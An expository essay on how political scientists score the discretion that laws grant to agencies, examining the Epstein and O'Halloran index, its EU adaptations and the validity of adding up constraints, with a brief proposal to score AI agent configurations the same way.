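# Validity problems in measures of statutory discretion and what they mean for measuring AI agents

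## What a measure of discretion tries to capture

A measure of statutory discretion is a number that estimates, from a law's text, how much freedom the law leaves to the government body that carries it out. The best-known example is in *Delegating Powers*, where the political scientists Epstein and O'Halloran (1999) scored 257 major laws that the US Congress passed between 1947 and 1992. Other scholars have adapted the method to European Union laws. Researchers use the scores to study when legislatures give power away and when they keep it.

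A measure of discretion has to distinguish laws that leave officials little to decide from laws that leave them a lot. In 1973 Congress raised Social Security benefits by exactly 11 percent, so the officials who sent out the payments only had to calculate the new amounts. The Communications Act of 1934, by contrast, created the Federal Communications Commission and told it to regulate wire and radio "as public convenience, interest, or necessity requires", which left the commission to decide what the public interest requires in a given case. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Communications Commission* (2019) traces the public interest mandate to the Radio Act of 1927. The American Television Alliance (2025), an industry group, quotes the 1934 wording at the start of its account of how Congress later took back some of the commission's freedom.

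In research on statutory discretion, the principal is whoever hands over authority, as Congress did in the Communications Act. An agency is a government body that carries out a law, such as the FCC. Delegation is a grant of authority to make substantive choices. For example, the Clean Air Act of 1970 required industries to use the "best available control technology" and left the Environmental Protection Agency to decide what counted as best.

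A constraint is a written limit or procedure that comes with delegated authority, such as a report, a time limit or a required approval. *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws* (Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from the early European Economic Community. A regulation required carriers to attach a transport document to each consignment of goods by 1 July 1961. It delegated the power to postpone that date to the European Commission, the Community's executive body. The constraint was that the Commission had to consult the Council, where the member governments sit, before postponing.

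Discretion is the freedom of choice that remains within the constraints. Suppose a farm law lets an agency set support prices anywhere between 60 and 90 percent of parity, a benchmark price based on the past purchasing power of farmers' crops. The agency then has discretion only within that 30-point range.

### Why legislatures delegate

*From Legislation to Regulation* (2019), an article in the *Administrative Law Review*, calls it a truism that American agencies can regulate only where a statute lets them. Agency freedom therefore begins with legislators choosing to grant it, and they have reasons to grant little of it.

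Epstein and O'Halloran (1999), in *The Nondelegation Doctrine and the Separation of Powers*, compare Congress's decision whether to write the details of a policy or leave them to an agency with a firm's decision whether to make a part or buy it. Writing the details takes time and expertise that few members have, and it sends the bill through committees where members trade votes for favours to their districts. But an agency may want something different from what Congress wants. In Epstein and O'Halloran's account, legislators write details until the political disadvantage of writing one more would equal that of delegating it.

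Congress delegates a great deal of authority over airline safety because the subject is technical, politicians get little credit for preventing crashes, and Congress and the regulators want much the same thing. It delegates very little over taxes, because a targeted tax break earns the gratitude of an organised group. A contemporary summary of the Tax Reform Act of 1969 listed 136 major provisions, only three of which delegated substantive authority to the executive.

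By the late 1980s many members of Congress wanted to save money by closing some military bases, but every threatened district would have opposed a law that named the bases. If the Defense Department chose them, its choices might be partisan. In 1988 Congress gave the choice to an independent commission, whose list would take effect unless Congress voted it down. The commission recommended closing 86 bases and reorganising 54 more, and the House overwhelmingly defeated a motion to disapprove the list.

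### Why the power comes with constraints

Legislators fear bureaucratic drift. Suppose the House, the Senate and the president agree on a law intended to produce a certain policy, and the agency then adopts a version closer to its own preferences. Reversing the agency would require a new law, which any of the three could block. If every possible correction would leave at least one of them worse off, the agency's version stands.

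The political scientists McCubbins, Noll and Weingast equated discretion with this protected zone, meaning whatever an agency can do without a coalition forming to undo it. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that a statute can limit an agency to much less. If Congress had written into the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970 that airborne benzene must not exceed one part per million, the Secretary of Labor would have had to apply that figure, and the courts would have struck down any other, whatever the coalitions in Congress. The choice of definition affects measurement because a researcher can count a statute's limits by reading it, but has to know what the House, the Senate, the president and the agency each want to find the protected zone.

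The 1988 base-closing law contained many constraints. No more than half of the commission's staff could be former Defense Department employees. The savings from each closure had to exceed its costs within six years. The secretary of defense had fifteen days to accept or reject the commission's entire list of closures, and Congress then had forty-five working days to disapprove the entire list.

Constraints also have drawbacks, because an agency that must clear every step with somebody else loses the speed and flexibility that made delegation attractive. Legislatures sometimes accept this loss. Huber and Shipan's *Deliberate Discretion* (2002) describes legislatures that adopt extremely detailed laws to micromanage policy, because bureaucrats with considerable autonomy can act against the legislature's interests.

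### Why researchers wanted a number

For decades, people argued about delegation without a shared way to measure it. In 1969 the political scientist Theodore Lowi charged that Congress was surrendering its powers to unelected officials. Legal scholars such as David Schoenbrod wanted the courts to revive the nondelegation doctrine, the rule that Congress may not give its lawmaking power to anyone else. Their opponents replied that Congress kept control less visibly, through procedures and interest groups that would complain when an agency strayed.

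Congress seldom cut an agency's budget or rejected a nominee, but this did not show how much control it had over agencies. In 1983 Weingast and Mark Moran pointed out that Congress might have no control, or control so complete that no agency dared to provoke it. Case law was little help either. The Supreme Court requires only that a statute supply an "intelligible principle" for the agency to follow, and when Epstein and O'Halloran wrote, the Court had struck down laws for lacking one in only two cases, both from the New Deal era.

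With a score for each law, a researcher can test whether Congress grants less freedom when the president belongs to the other party, or more when the subject is complicated. Epstein and O'Halloran built their index to test predictions like these. It combines the share of a law's provisions that delegate with the variety of constraints in the law. Researchers have since sought to measure thousands of laws rather than hundreds, which is too many to read by hand. *Identifying Delegation and Constraints in Legislative Texts* (Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues, 2026) applies a computational method to EU law.

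### Intent, text and use

A score based on a law's text might be meant to measure what lawmakers intended, how much freedom the text grants, or how much of that freedom the agency uses. The literature does not always distinguish these. For example, Franchino and colleagues describe constraints as core components of "formal executive discretion", which concerns the text, but judge rival measures by how well they capture legislators' intent.

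The usual terms for two of the three are formal discretion, the freedom the written text grants (*de jure*), and actual discretion, the freedom the agency exercises in practice (*de facto*). The two can differ widely, as Epstein and O'Halloran's history of base closings before 1988 shows. A round of nearly five hundred closings after the Vietnam War had angered members of Congress, who resented the lost jobs and suspected that the cuts fell mainly on Democrats. In 1976 Congress began requiring a full environmental impact statement before any base could close.

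The text of that requirement left the Defense Department its power to close bases and added one procedural duty, so a coder would record a single constraint and score formal discretion as high. But Congress meant the requirement as retaliation, and in practice the department lost its freedom to close bases, with closings stopping for the next twelve years. When the department tried to shrink Loring Air Force Base in Maine, the environmental clearances took long enough for opponents to organise. The Senate passed a bill against the plan, which the department dropped before the House had acted. A score would have described the 1976 text accurately, but it would have predicted the department's behaviour badly and shown little about what Congress intended.

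Intent is the hardest of the three to identify, since a legislature has hundreds of members who vote for the same clause for different reasons. The six-year rule was in the 1988 law because Representative Herbert Bateman of Virginia wanted to keep Fort Monroe open, though the rule reads like ordinary cost control. Fort Monroe held so much old refuse, including unexploded Confederate shells, that the cost of cleaning it up would have exceeded the savings for at least twenty-five years, and it stayed off the final list. Sometimes there is no intent to find. *From Legislation to Regulation* notes that a statute may leave an agency a "zone of ambiguity" by accident as well as by design.

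Text is easier to check because two people can look at the same page, though they may read it differently. American law caps the national reach of any one company's television stations at 39 percent of households, which looks as firm as an 11 percent benefit increase. But opponents of the cap argue that the FCC can revise or waive it under its general rulemaking authority. The American Television Alliance, which defends the cap, replies that the statute's language and structure rule this out. A coder who scores the clause as leaving no discretion has taken a side in that dispute, probably without realizing it.

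The most modest claim an index can support is about formal discretion. Inferring what the legislature intended, or how discretion is used in practice, from the same number requires evidence beyond the text of the law.

### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable to the degree that repeated coding of the same text gives the same score, and valid to the degree that the score measures what its makers say it measures. *International Authority* (2017), a book that constructs a measure of the authority of 76 international organisations, treats reliability as necessary for validity but not sufficient, and warns that researchers can increase reliability by sacrificing validity. Coders will agree when they are given simple, unambiguous cues, even if those cues are poor signs of the concept being measured. The book gives the example of budgets. Spending is easy to record consistently, but the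 amount an organisation spends is weak evidence of its power to decide how to spend it.

Agreement can mislead physicists as well. The same book describes a team that announced in 2014 that it had detected gravitational waves, after a second instrument produced the same observation as the first. Later analysis suggested that both instruments had picked up dust in our galaxy.

For statutory indices, the problem starts with the people who code the statutes. Epstein and O'Halloran acknowledge in *Delegating Powers* that they had to rely partly on individual judgment to build their index, and they wrote systematic coding rules to limit subjectivity. Such rules help coders agree, but they don't ensure that the agreed answer is right. That is a question of validity, which comes in several kinds.

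Content validity is the extent to which a measure covers the whole concept. Epstein and O'Halloran look for fourteen kinds of constraint, but under rulemaking procedures they count only requirements that go beyond the Administrative Procedure Act, the general statute on how federal agencies make rules. Leaving out duties that all agencies share does little harm when comparing American laws with each other, but it could badly distort a comparison with a country that writes the same duties into each law.

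Convergent validity is agreement with other measures of the same thing. Franchino and colleagues computed two constraint scores for the same set of EU laws, one from the variety of constraints in a law and the other from how often constraints occur relative to the law's length. The correlation between the scores was 0.70 for constraints on the Commission and 0.44 for constraints on national authorities, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relation and 0 is no linear relation. Squaring the correlation for national authorities shows that the two scores share only about a fifth of their variation, so a researcher studying those authorities could well reach a different conclusion by switching scores. Even a high correlation would not have been conclusive, because both scores rely on the same hand-coded laws and would reflect the same coding mistakes.

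A measure of discretion has predictive validity if its scores predict how agencies behave. Agencies under high-scoring laws should then use their powers more freely than agencies under low-scoring ones. Researchers need predictive validity if they use a score to anticipate what an agency will do, but not if they claim only to describe the texts of laws.

### AI agents and their configurations

People and firms that deploy AI agents delegate authority in writing, as legislatures do. An AI agent is a software system built on an AI model that uses tools to act on someone's behalf, for example by searching files, sending messages or making payments. Its deployer supplies a configuration, which consists of written instructions, a list of the tools the system can use, and permission settings that fix what it may do alone and what needs a person's approval. A shop, as the principal, might instruct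 an agent to settle complaints fairly, connect it to the order records and the payment system, and require a manager's approval for any refund above $200. "Fairly" delegates a judgment much as "public interest" does in a statute, and the manager's approval resembles a constraint already on Epstein and O'Halloran's list, the requirement that another official approve a decision before it takes effect. Someone could therefore count delegations and constraints in configurations as political scientists count them in laws, and compare how much freedom different deployers grant. This proposal is still being tested. Configurations resemble statutes in form, but a measure that describes a statute tolerably well might describe a configuration badly, or might describe it well without indicating what the system does.

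## How the Epstein and O'Halloran index is calculated

To score a law, Epstein and O'Halloran calculate the share of its major provisions that delegate authority to the executive, then reduce that share according to how many kinds of constraint the law contains. The result is the discretion index, a number between 0 and 1.

### Choosing the laws and counting provisions

The sample comes from *Divided We Govern* (1991), in which the political scientist David Mayhew listed 267 important enactments from 1947 to 1990. Mayhew first used year-end roundups in the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*, then later judgments by historians and other observers. Epstein and O'Halloran added the important laws of 1991 and 1992. They removed treaties and constitutional amendments, along with any laws that Congressional Quarterly, a publisher that reports on Congress, had not summarised in enough detail,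 which left 257 laws. Because the sample includes only laws judged important, its averages don't describe the routine bills that Congress passes every year.

The counts also come from the Congressional Quarterly summaries, each of which lists a law's major provisions. Laws in the sample have 45 provisions on average, with a range of 1 to 674. A coder marks every provision that gives the executive discretionary authority. The delegation ratio, r, is the number of marked provisions divided by the total.

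### Fourteen kinds of constraint

The coder then checks the law for fourteen kinds of constraint, which Epstein and O'Halloran identified from earlier research on congressional oversight and from reading the laws. The last column of the table below gives the share of sampled laws that contain each kind.

| Kind of constraint | What the coder looks for | Share of laws |
|---|---|---|
| Rulemaking requirements | Set procedures for making rules or deciding cases, beyond the Administrative Procedure Act | 79% |
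| Reporting requirements | Specific reports on the agency's rulemaking | 55% |
| Time limits | A date on which delegated authority expires | 50% |
| Spending limits | A maximum sum for an activity | 50% |
| Exemptions | A group, product or interest that escapes some regulation for a period | 46% |
| Appointment limits | Limits on executive appointments beyond the Senate's consent | 32% |
| Consultation requirements | A duty to consult someone before final action | 29% |
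| Appeals procedures | A way for people harmed by a decision to appeal | 26% |
| Compensations | Extra time or another concession for a particular group | 16% |
| Legislative veto | A power for Congress alone to cancel a regulation afterwards | 13% |
| Legislative action | A need for Congress's approval before a decision takes effect | 12% |
| Public hearings | An explicit requirement to hold them | 12% |
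| Executive action | A need for approval from the president or another agency | 11% |
| Direct oversight | Review by an outsider, such as a General Accounting Office audit | 7% |

Each kind of constraint is either present or absent, so a law that requires one public hearing gets the same mark as a law that requires twenty. The constraint ratio, f, is the number of kinds present divided by fourteen. The average law contained between four and five kinds, and the most constrained law contained twelve.

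### Combining the two ratios

The discretion index, d, combines the ratios as follows:

d = r(1 − f)

In this formula, the delegation ratio represents how much authority Congress delegates, and the constraint ratio represents the share of that authority it takes back. A constraint ratio of 0.5 therefore lowers the discretion index by 0.5 when the delegation ratio is 1, but by only 0.05 when the delegation ratio is 0.1. If Congress delegates nothing, constraints have no effect on the index.

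Epstein and O'Halloran calculate discretion as r − fr, or equivalently r(1 − f), where r is the delegation ratio and f is the constraint ratio. The product fr is the part of the delegated authority that the constraints remove. They multiplied the ratios before subtracting to avoid negative scores and to put delegation and constraints into common units. Subtracting f directly from r would have no clear meaning, because r is a share of a law's provisions and f is a share of a checklist.

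Suppose a law has 50 major provisions, 20 of which delegate authority, and contains seven of the fourteen kinds of constraint. Then r is 20/50, or 0.40, and f is 7/14, or 0.50. The index is 0.40 × (1 − 0.50), or 0.20.

Simple subtraction would give this law a score of −0.10, which makes no sense for a law that delegates authority in 20 places. Among the real laws in the sample, the average delegation ratio is lower than the average constraint ratio, so a law with average values of both would also score below zero.

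Under the formula, a constraint also lowers the score more when a law delegates more authority. Adding one more kind of constraint would lower the imaginary law's score by about 0.03, but would lower the score of the Tax Reform Act of 1969, where three of 136 provisions delegated authority, by less than 0.002. With simple subtraction, it would lower either law's score by 0.07.

Quite different laws can get the same score. A law that delegated in a fifth of its provisions and contained no constraints would score 0.20, the same as the imaginary law with seven kinds of constraint. Explaining a low score therefore requires looking at the two ratios separately. The formula also assumes that each kind of constraint removes the same fraction of the delegated authority, one fourteenth. Epstein and O'Halloran support this assumption with a statistical technique called factor analysis.

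### Averages and trends

Across the 257 laws, the delegation ratio averages 28.4 percent, the constraint ratio 31.0 percent and the discretion index 18.3 percent. Putting the two average ratios into the formula gives a slightly higher figure, about 20 percent. The average index is lower because laws that delegate more also tend to contain more kinds of constraint. The published averages and standard deviations imply a correlation of about 0.33 between the two ratios.

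Only nine laws score above 0.5, while twenty-five delegate nothing and score 0. Epstein and O'Halloran take this as evidence against critics such as Lowi, who thought Congress was giving away its powers wholesale. The average score is weak evidence for their argument because it depends on the length of the checklist. If the checklist had included fourteen more kinds of constraint that no law in the sample contained, every constraint ratio would have halved, and average discretion for the same laws would have risen from 0.18 to 0.23.

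Comparisons between laws scored with the same checklist are safer. Average discretion was high in the 1960s, low in the 1980s, and drifted downward over the whole period. Epstein and O'Halloran also looked at the delegation and constraint ratios separately, and found that Congress kept delegating roughly the same share of its decisions but placed more constraints on them.

### The test of divided government

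Epstein and O'Halloran used regressions to test whether Congress grants less discretion when the other party holds the White House. These regressions estimate how the score changes with one factor while holding others fixed. Epstein and O'Halloran counted government as unified if one party held the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and as divided otherwise.

Divided government lowered the index by 0.04 on average, which is more than a fifth of the average score. For a typical law of 45 provisions, Congress would lower the score by about as much if it added two more kinds of constraint or delegated in two or three fewer provisions. The score was also about 0.017 lower when the opposition party's margin in seats, a finer measure of divided government, was ten percentage points larger. Both results were statistically significant.

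The same regressions supported two other parts of the theory. Congress granted more discretion on complicated subjects, measured by the number of hearings the responsible committee held. It also granted more when the majority-party members of the committee that reported the bill differed from the rest of their party, presumably because other legislators trusted that committee less.

Some of the 0.04 figure for divided government may reflect a general decline in discretion. Discretion was falling over the period, and divided government was much more common after 1968 than before, but the regressions in the law review article include no variable for the year. The outcome in the regressions is also the combined score, so they don't show whether a Congress facing a president of the other party delegates less or constrains more.

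### Do the extreme scores look right?

A measure has face validity if its scores look sensible to someone who knows the cases. Epstein and O'Halloran checked for this by listing the laws at each end of the scale.

The lowest scores seem to mostly fit their theory. Most of the twenty-five laws that score 0 are tax laws or increases in Social Security benefits and the minimum wage. The Internal Revenue Code of 1954 had 71 major provisions and the Economic Recovery Tax Act of 1981 had 80, and coders found no delegations in either. But the law that made Martin Luther King's birthday a public holiday also scores 0, because its one provision left nothing for an agency to decide. A zero can mean that Congress settled dozens of contested details itself, or that there were no details to settle.

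The laws that score highest are on defence, the environment, health and social policy. Epstein and O'Halloran argue that Congress has little to gain politically from writing the details of these laws itself. The National Aeronautics and Space Act of 1958, which created NASA, scores 0.51, the National Defense Education Act of 1958 scores 0.64, and the Health Research Facilities Amendments of 1965 score 0.93. The top score of 1.00 goes to a 1961 appropriation for aid to Latin America, called the Inter-American Program, and to the Selective Service Amendments Act of 1969, a short law that let the president change the order in which men were drafted.

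The index measures the share of a law's content that is left to the executive, regardless of how much the law covers. In a law with one major provision, the delegation ratio can only be 0 or 1. If that provision delegates and the coder finds no constraint, the law gets the maximum score, however narrow its subject. It would therefore be odd to conclude that the draft amendment gave the executive twice as much freedom as the founding law of a space agency.

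The appropriation's score of 1.00 is also puzzling because that score requires a complete absence of constraints. An appropriation specifies a sum of money, and the checklist of constraints includes a maximum sum for an activity.

### Extending the American data

Clouser McCann and Shipan (2021), in *How many major US laws delegate to federal agencies?*, extended the study of major American laws to 2016. They asked whether each law delegates to an agency at all, a simpler question than Epstein and O'Halloran's, and found that more than 99 percent do. The number of agencies that receive authority in each law has also grown. Because they recorded the presence of delegation rather than its share, their work doesn't supply discretion scores for the later laws, but it is relevant to the twenty-five zeros.

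The *Online Appendices* to their article describe how they looked for delegation. They used a database of agencies' regulations, searched the full text of each law for words such as "secretary" and "commission", and checked for provisions that let courts review agency action. They found delegation in many of the laws that Epstein and O'Halloran had scored 0. For instance, the Internal Revenue Code of 1954 let the Treasury secretary decide which banks could receive tax payments, and when and how.

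The Public Health Cigarette Smoking Act also scores zero, but it is a harder case. Its policy is three sentences long and consists of the exact warning required on each packet and a ban on cigarette advertising on television and radio. The *Online Appendices* say the act still delegates, most clearly by allowing the Federal Trade Commission to make rules on tobacco advertising after July 1971 if it first notified Congress. They also suggest that the act let the Justice Department decide whether to take violations to court, which would include judging whether a warning was "conspicuous". But if the choice to prosecute counts as delegation, almost any law with a penalty delegates.

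These findings don't refute the zeros, because Epstein and O'Halloran counted delegations among the major provisions in a summary, which is unlikely to mention the choice of banks to collect taxes. But they show that a zero doesn't prove an agency had no choices to make. It is a sign that Congress kept the main decisions.

The two publications also differ on which laws Epstein and O'Halloran coded as containing no delegation. The *Online Appendices* include the 1961 appropriation and the 1969 draft amendments among these laws, which must score 0 under the formula, but Epstein and O'Halloran's own article gives both 1.00. Conversely, seven of the article's twenty-five zeros, including the King holiday, appear in the appendices as laws that only a different pair of researchers, Farhang and Yaver, had coded as non-delegating. Moving two laws from 1.00 to 0 would lower the sample average by less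 than 0.01, so the broad results probably hold. A study that relied on the scores of particular laws would need to establish which version was right.

### Franchino's version for the European Union

Franchino (2004), in *Delegating Powers in the European Community*, applied Epstein and O'Halloran's theory and index to 158 major European Community legislative acts from 1958 to 1993. The Council of Ministers, which adopted the acts, could rely on two different executives to carry out a law, the European Commission or the member states' administrations, so each law needs two sets of scores. For example, the early transport regulation's requirement that the Commission consult the Council limits the Commission but not national officials.

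Franchino's checklist has twelve kinds of constraint instead of fourteen, so each kind removes a twelfth of the delegated authority, and a law with six of them has a constraint ratio of 0.50. A score of 0.20 therefore represents a different amount of discretion in the European and American systems, though scores within each system remain comparable.

In *The Powers of the Union* (2007), Franchino concluded that most EU laws rely heavily on national administrations and leave them ample discretion, but tightly limit the Commission's role. Migliorati (2020), in *Where does implementation lie?*, used the same method on 309 laws from 1985 to 2016 and found national discretion about twice as high as the Commission's. That comparison mixes whether a law gave the Commission implementing powers with how tightly it constrained them. The Commission's discretion was 0 in 107 laws, but 104 laws gave implementing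 powers to national administrations alone, so constraints on the Commission's powers could explain only a few of its zeros.

The rules for identifying delegation also had to change. Migliorati counts a provision as delegating to national administrations if it exempts member states from part of a law, whereas exemptions are on the American list of constraints. The difference is reasonable, since an exemption for a member state gives more freedom to the government that carries out the law, while an exemption for an industry reduces what an agency can regulate. But a coder who applied the American checklist to EU laws unchanged would have scored some grants of discretion as constraints.

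Migliorati compares the two executives within one law by subtracting the national discretion score from the Commission's. Both scores are in the same units, so a negative result is meaningful here and shows that national officials have more discretion. The Commission had more discretion relative to national officials when the Council could pass a law by qualified majority instead of unanimity. Franchino had predicted this, reasoning that the Commission, which proposes the laws, then has fewer governments to win over.

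## Whether constraints can be added up with equal weights

Epstein and O'Halloran's index lowers a law's score by r/14 for each additional kind of constraint, where r is the delegation ratio. The reduction is the same for every kind, regardless of what else the law contains.

Using a fixed reduction for each constraint assumes equal weighting and additivity. Equal weighting means that a duty to file reports reduces an agency's freedom as much as a duty to get Congress's approval. Additivity means that a constraint reduces the agency's freedom by the same amount whether it stands alone or beside twelve others. Better weights will repair the index if only equal weighting fails, but if additivity fails, the formula itself has to change because no set of weights will work.

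The Trade Agreements Act of 1979, which put the results of a round of international trade talks into American law, scores 0.203. Its delegation ratio is about 0.41, and it contains seven of the fourteen kinds of constraint, including a reporting requirement and a requirement that Congress approve a decision before it takes effect. Removing either of these two requirements alone would have raised the score to 0.232, though almost everyone in the executive branch would have preferred one change to the other.

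In their coding rules, Epstein and O'Halloran describe required legislative approval as more stringent than a legislative veto. An agency decision subject to a veto stands unless Congress acts against it, while one that requires approval fails unless Congress acts for it. Congress often does nothing, so the difference is large, yet each constraint lowers the score by r/14. Constraints of the same kind also count equally even when they differ in strength, so a spending limit of a million dollars gets the same mark as a limit of a billion. The force of a constraint can also change over time. Legislative veto clauses became unenforceable after the Supreme Court ruled against them in *INS v. Chadha* in 1983, but a coder would still have marked them as present.

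### What the factor analysis supports

Epstein and O'Halloran defend the simple sum with a factor analysis, which uses the correlations among observed variables to estimate whether one or more unobserved factors could have produced them. Here, the variables record whether each law contains each kind of constraint. Each variable receives a loading, which is its correlation with the factor when there is only one. The loadings ranged from 0.26 to 0.54, and Epstein and O'Halloran took this to mean that the constraints lie on one dimension and deserve roughly equal weights.

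Every loading is positive, which counts in favour of adding the constraints together. Laws with one kind of constraint tend to contain others. If public hearings had loaded negatively, perhaps because Congress used them in place of other constraints, adding them to the rest would have been hard to justify.

The size of the loadings is less reassuring. Squaring a loading gives the variable's communality, which is the share of its variance that the factor accounts for. Uniqueness is 1 minus communality, according to UCLA's *factor analysis*, a guide to reading statistical output. In Epstein and O'Halloran's results, uniqueness ran from 0.70 to 0.93, so the factor accounted for at most about 30 percent of the variance in any one constraint. The average across all fourteen was about 15 percent.

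Part of that weakness comes from using yes-or-no data. Direct oversight appears in 7 percent of the laws and rulemaking requirements in 79 percent. Even if every law with direct oversight also had rulemaking requirements, the correlation between the two would be only about 0.14, because most laws with rulemaking requirements would still lack direct oversight. Rare constraints therefore tend to get low loadings, even when every law that has them also has the common ones.

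Weak indicators can also add up to a decent measure, much as a test made of mediocre questions can still rank students. Loadings of this size imply an average correlation of about 0.15 between two kinds of constraint. With fourteen kinds, the standard formula for the internal consistency of a sum gives about 0.7, where 1 is perfect.

But the loadings don't imply equal weights. The best estimate of a single factor weights each variable by its loading divided by its uniqueness, so the constraint with a loading of 0.54 would get nearly three times the weight of the one with a loading of 0.26.

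The claim that there is only one dimension is also in doubt. Epstein and O'Halloran report tests of one factor against none and of one factor against more. Stata's *factor analysis*, a sample of the statistics program's output, shows the same pair of tests for a model with three factors. In the test against more factors, the null hypothesis is that the factors already in the model are enough. Epstein and O'Halloran's result on this test was significant, which on the standard reading rejects the single dimension they wanted to establish.

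That rejection isn't conclusive. The test assumes normally distributed variables, but yes-or-no marks aren't normally distributed, and in large samples it detects departures too small to matter. In the Stata example, the three retained factors also fail the test. The sensible next step is to compare models with different numbers of factors. SAS's *Example 34.3 Maximum Likelihood Factor Analysis* tries one, two and three factors before settling on two. For the constraint data, a further factor might separate constraints that apply before a decision, such as consultation, from those that apply afterwards, such as audits.

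Even a perfect factor analysis wouldn't show how tightly each constraint binds, because loadings only show which constraints occur together. A severe constraint could have a low loading because Congress tends to use it alone, and a trivial one could have a high loading because drafters put it in every large bill.

The factor might plausibly represent how much Congress wanted to constrain the agency, with each constraint a sign of that intent. If so, adding up the constraints is reasonable, since several weak signs of the same thing are better evidence than one. But an agency's formal discretion is whatever the constraints leave open, so each constraint matters for what it forbids. The factor analysis therefore gives some support for using the constraint ratio to measure intent, but much less for using the index to measure formal discretion.

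### Substitutes, complements and decisive constraints

Suppose an agency can choose among 100 equally important options but needs approval from both the president and Congress. The president and Congress would each refuse 40 options. The number left to the agency depends on how much their objections overlap.

| Overlap between the two sets of refusals | Options left | Rule that gives this answer |
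|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | Add the two losses |
| As much as chance would produce | 36 | Multiply the shares left, 0.6 × 0.6 |
| Complete | 60 | Count only the strictest constraint |

Adding constraints up is correct only when they forbid entirely different things. If the president and Congress want the same policies, requiring approval from both limits the agency little more than requiring it from one. If they want opposite policies, the same two requirements leave the agency very little room. A coder would find two kinds of constraint in either case, and in a law with the trade act's delegation ratio they would lower the index by about 0.06.

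This matters for Epstein and O'Halloran's main test, which concerns discretion under divided government. When the president and Congress disagree, fewer agency actions would win approval from both, so the same text can leave an agency less freedom under divided government even though its index score stays the same.

Constraints are complements when their combined effect is greater than the sum of their separate effects. Suppose a law lets Congress veto an agency's rules but doesn't require the agency to report them. Congress would overlook most of the rules it disliked, so the veto might rule out only 5 of the agency's 100 options. A reporting requirement with no veto might rule out none. With both in the law, Congress might block 40. Adding weights that are correct for each constraint alone would give 5, as would multiplying the shares of options each leaves open or counting only the strictest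 constraint. Only a formula with a separate term for the combination could give 40.

Clear instructions and access to the courts may be complements of this kind, because an instruction binds an agency more firmly if someone can sue when the agency ignores it. McCann, Shipan and Wang (2021), in *Measuring the Legislative Design of Judicial Review of Agency Actions*, checked whether the two appear together in 420 major American laws that delegated authority between 1947 and 2016. They used a law's length relative to other laws in its policy area as a sign of tight instructions. The longer half of the laws exposed agencies to more court review, but the gap was only 0.126 on a scale about 3.1 points long. When they instead correlated exposure with discretion in four bands, the relationship wasn't statistically significant. This is weak evidence that Congress uses the two together, and using them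 together wouldn't by itself show that they bind an agency more than the sum of their separate effects.

A single constraint can remove almost all of an agency's discretion while barely lowering its score. Suppose a law leaves every decision to an agency, but none takes effect until Congress votes for it. The delegation ratio is 1 and the law contains one kind of constraint, so it scores 13/14, or 0.93. The Health Research Facilities Amendments of 1965 have the same score, and they gave an agency some of the widest discretion in Epstein and O'Halloran's sample. A spending limit of zero dollars would have the same effect on the agency and on the score. The same problem arises when an AI agent's configuration contains one absolute prohibition among many mild rules.

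A decisive clause can also make other clauses irrelevant. McCann and colleagues cite the Energy Security Act of 1980, which barred every court from reviewing certain findings by the board of the Synthetic Fuel Corporation. For those findings, any clauses on who may sue, in which court or by what date would have no effect.

The delegation ratio also uses equal weights, since it counts every delegating provision once, however broad it is. In a law with 50 major provisions, a power to regulate a whole industry in the public interest and a power to postpone a filing deadline each add 0.02 to the ratio. Because the constraint ratio applies to the law as a whole, a hearing requirement attached only to the deadline power would also reduce the discretion measured for the broad power.

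### Other rules of combination

The smallest change a researcher could make is to multiply instead of add. Each kind of constraint would then leave the agency 13/14 of whatever freedom it had before, so later constraints would remove less than earlier ones. Under a law with four kinds, close to the average, the agency would keep 74 percent of the delegated authority with multiplication and 71 percent with addition. The difference becomes large only for heavily constrained laws. Under a law with twelve kinds, the most in the sample, the agency would keep 41 percent with multiplication and 14 percent with addition. For most laws, then, the choice matters little as long as every kind has the same weight.

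Scoring each law by its strictest constraint would handle substitutes and decisive clauses well. But it would ignore the law's milder constraints, which is a mistake when they forbid things the strictest one doesn't. It would also require rating how strict each constraint is, which the checklist doesn't do.

Experts could supply the ratings. Administrative lawyers, for instance, might judge that one required approval restricts an agency as much as five required reports. But having to report to a hostile committee may restrict an agency more than needing approval from a friendly one, so a weight that suits one law may be wrong for another. Franchino, Migliorati and colleagues, in *Concepts and measures of bureaucratic constraints in European Union laws*, accept that constraints don't restrict officials equally, but consider weighting far from straightforward in practice. They also find that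 wrong weights distort a score based on the variety of constraints no more than one based on their frequency, so switching between the two wouldn't avoid the problem.

Some researchers derive the weights from the data. Franchino and colleagues cite an index of the European Commission's discretion in external relations, by Gastinger and Dür, in which the weights of the five indicators depend on how often they appear. This avoids arguments about expert judgment, but how often a constraint appears is a poor measure of how much it limits discretion. If a researcher weighted the American checklist by frequency, rulemaking requirements, which appear in 79 percent of the laws, would count more than six times as much as required approval by Congress, which appears in 12 percent.

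A cumulative scale avoids weights by putting features in order. *International Authority* uses one with seven steps to score the systems that international organisations have for settling legal disputes. The first step is whether the system covers all member states, and the last is whether national courts can refer cases to it. On a perfect cumulative scale, an organisation that passes any step has passed all the earlier ones, so a score of four would show exactly which four features it has. A law with four kinds of constraint, by contrast, could have any of 1,001 combinations. The real organisations fit the pattern well, scoring 0.76 on a standard measure of fit where 1 means no exceptions and anything above 0.5 counts as strong.

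But the order doesn't make the steps equal in size. Each of the first four features is present in 57 to 63 percent of the organisations, and each of the last three in only 16 to 26 percent. The book also keeps the range of an organisation's policies separate from its authority, because combining them would require the strong assumption that a change in one is equivalent to a change in the other. Counting a reporting requirement and an approval requirement equally requires the same kind of assumption.

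The most elaborate alternative is a latent-variable model, which estimates an unobserved quantity from several observed signs of it. McCann and colleagues built one because they faced the same weighting problem with judicial review. A law can forbid or allow review, set a deadline for suing, name the court, limit who may sue, and specify how far the court should defer to the agency. Their model treats these features as signs of how exposed the agency is to the courts, and estimates how strongly each one reflects that exposure (its loading). The researchers required in advance only that permission for review raise exposure and a ban lower it. They also kept the number of days allowed for suing, whereas Epstein and O'Halloran would have recorded only that a limit existed.

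Many of the resulting scores look sensible. The Energy Security Act scores −1.21, which means that its agencies are well shielded from the courts, while the Gun Control Act of 1968, under which a court could order the government to grant a licence, scores 1.07. But the loading for *de novo* review, in which a court considers the matter afresh and can substitute its own judgment for the agency's, is only slightly positive, even though such review ought to expose an agency more than almost anything else. Instructions to check whether the agency had substantial evidence have one of the highest loadings, although that standard usually leaves an agency more room.

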